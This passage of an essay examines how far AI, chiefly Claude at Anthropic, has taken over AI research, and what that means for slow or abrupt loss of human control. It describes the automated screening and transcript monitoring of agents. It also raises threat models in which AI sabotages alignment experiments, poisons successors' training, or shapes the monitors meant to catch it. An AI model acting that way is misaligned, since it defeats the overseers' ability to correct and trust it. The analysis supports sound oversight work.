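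*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. By this method, Claude led under 1% of the work in February.

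This is the best available figure for how much authority any organisation has handed to AI, but Claude produced it by examining its own work. Nothing suggests that Claude biased the result, but the situation is similar to that of the hypothetical police software that compiled its own crime statistics. It would help if people occasionally checked the figure by rating a few hundred of the tasks themselves.

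About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in all. Human review of every step is already impossible at this scale, because Anthropic would need around 17,000 people doing nothing else to spend ten seconds on each of a billion decisions a month.

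A second system examines what agents have already done. According to 凤凰网, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. Engineers also look at agents' work as part of their jobs, so people review much more than those 50 transcripts. But Anthropic relies on software to choose the cases its safety reviewers most need to see. AI at Anthropic formally makes decisions subject to review, but no person reviews most of the individual steps.

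### What slow drift still lacks

Some of the conditions for slow drift were in place before 2026. Institutions already pursue proxies, as New York's police did with reported crime. The study of Claude conversations found that people also take advice from AI on personal decisions and sometimes regret it.

Competition is also pushing companies to delegate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI build its own successors and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals otherwise. By his account, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, although its chief executive has publicly called for a coordinated slowdown. This is very close to the competitive pressure Clarke describes.

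The condition not yet met is that people's work no longer matters. Early in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that algorithms made only a small share of economic choices, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation, and that individual people guided most of the rest. Agents have spread a lot since then, but mostly in software. Even Anthropic, which has unlimited access to its own models and strong reasons to use them, still needs people to choose problems and supervise. A hospital or a haulage company is probably much further from doing without people. Workers therefore still have nearly all of their leverage, which would let them reverse a drift if they noticed it.

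People could lose some of that protection before AI takes over their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to have it. If students stopped training as accountants in 2027 because they expected AI to do the work by 2032, the country would have fewer people able to take accounting back, even if AI took longer than expected. So reversibility can fall while breadth is still low, and a government that tracked only the share of work done by AI would miss the decline.

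### Whether any function could fail abruptly

An abrupt failure needs AI to have real authority over something that people depend on and couldn't restore in time. The documented cases look like this on the four-part scale:

| Case | Breadth | Authority | Criticality | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane forecasting | One narrow task | Advises | High | Good, at a cost of about a day's warning |
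| Cryptocurrency trading by agents | Very small | Acts without review | Low | Good |
| Customers' coding agents | Wide in software, small elsewhere | Mixed, with a person involved in most actions | Depends on the program | Good for single changes, worse if staff stop understanding the code |
| AI research at Anthropic | Narrow | Leads about a quarter of the work under supervision | Potentially very high | Possible, but expensive against rivals |

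None of them clearly combines all three. But the figures don't cover armies, power grids or military communications, where the combination would be most dangerous, so some government may already have gone further without it showing in the figures.

AI research comes closest, and it is critical in an unusual way because a fault in a system that helps build AI can end up in every later model, including models that hospitals use and models that monitor other models. A fault in a hospital's own AI, by comparison, mostly harms that hospital. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an essay in favour of tracking the trend, raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of their successors.

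This would also weaken the protection that comes from using different models for different functions. If one compromised system had helped train all ten systems in the earlier takeover example, they might behave more like copies of each other.

People still make most of the consequential choices in AI research, such as which direction it should take. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the danger as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that makes those choices. In one experiment, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result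 did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

People may not keep choosing the direction of research for long. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favors the models because it uses only moments at which the researchers had chosen poorly, so the improvement between models is more informative than either score.

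Taking the research back would be possible but costly. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from August to October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises its estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI tentatively responsible for 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, a company that gave up AI help would drop from 2 to about 1.2 times its old pace. It would lose around 40% of its speed, which could be ruinous against rivals, but it would still be able to do research. (The estimate is rough: the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.)

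The calculation also assumes that staff keep their skills. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything broke, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two people, and both could presumably relearn what they knew a year earlier. Relearning would be harder after five years, or if they had to repair systems that no person had ever understood.

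Christiano's *What failure looks like* allows for this case, in which fast progress moves both problems inside a laboratory. The slow version would be safety research that only looks convincing. In the abrupt version, influence-seeking systems would use their place in the laboratory to shape their successors and the monitors meant to catch them. Both could become irreversible while AI did only a tiny share of society's work, though the systems would still need a way to stop people from shutting the laboratory down.

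The evidence suggests that Anthropic had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a judgement about July may not hold for long.

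Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree in advance on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that laboratories must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit and still build much more capable AI researchers, so the limit would itself be a proxy that companies had a reason to game.

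Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory was approaching the point of no return. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. METR had nearly that much access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but it disclosed there that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.
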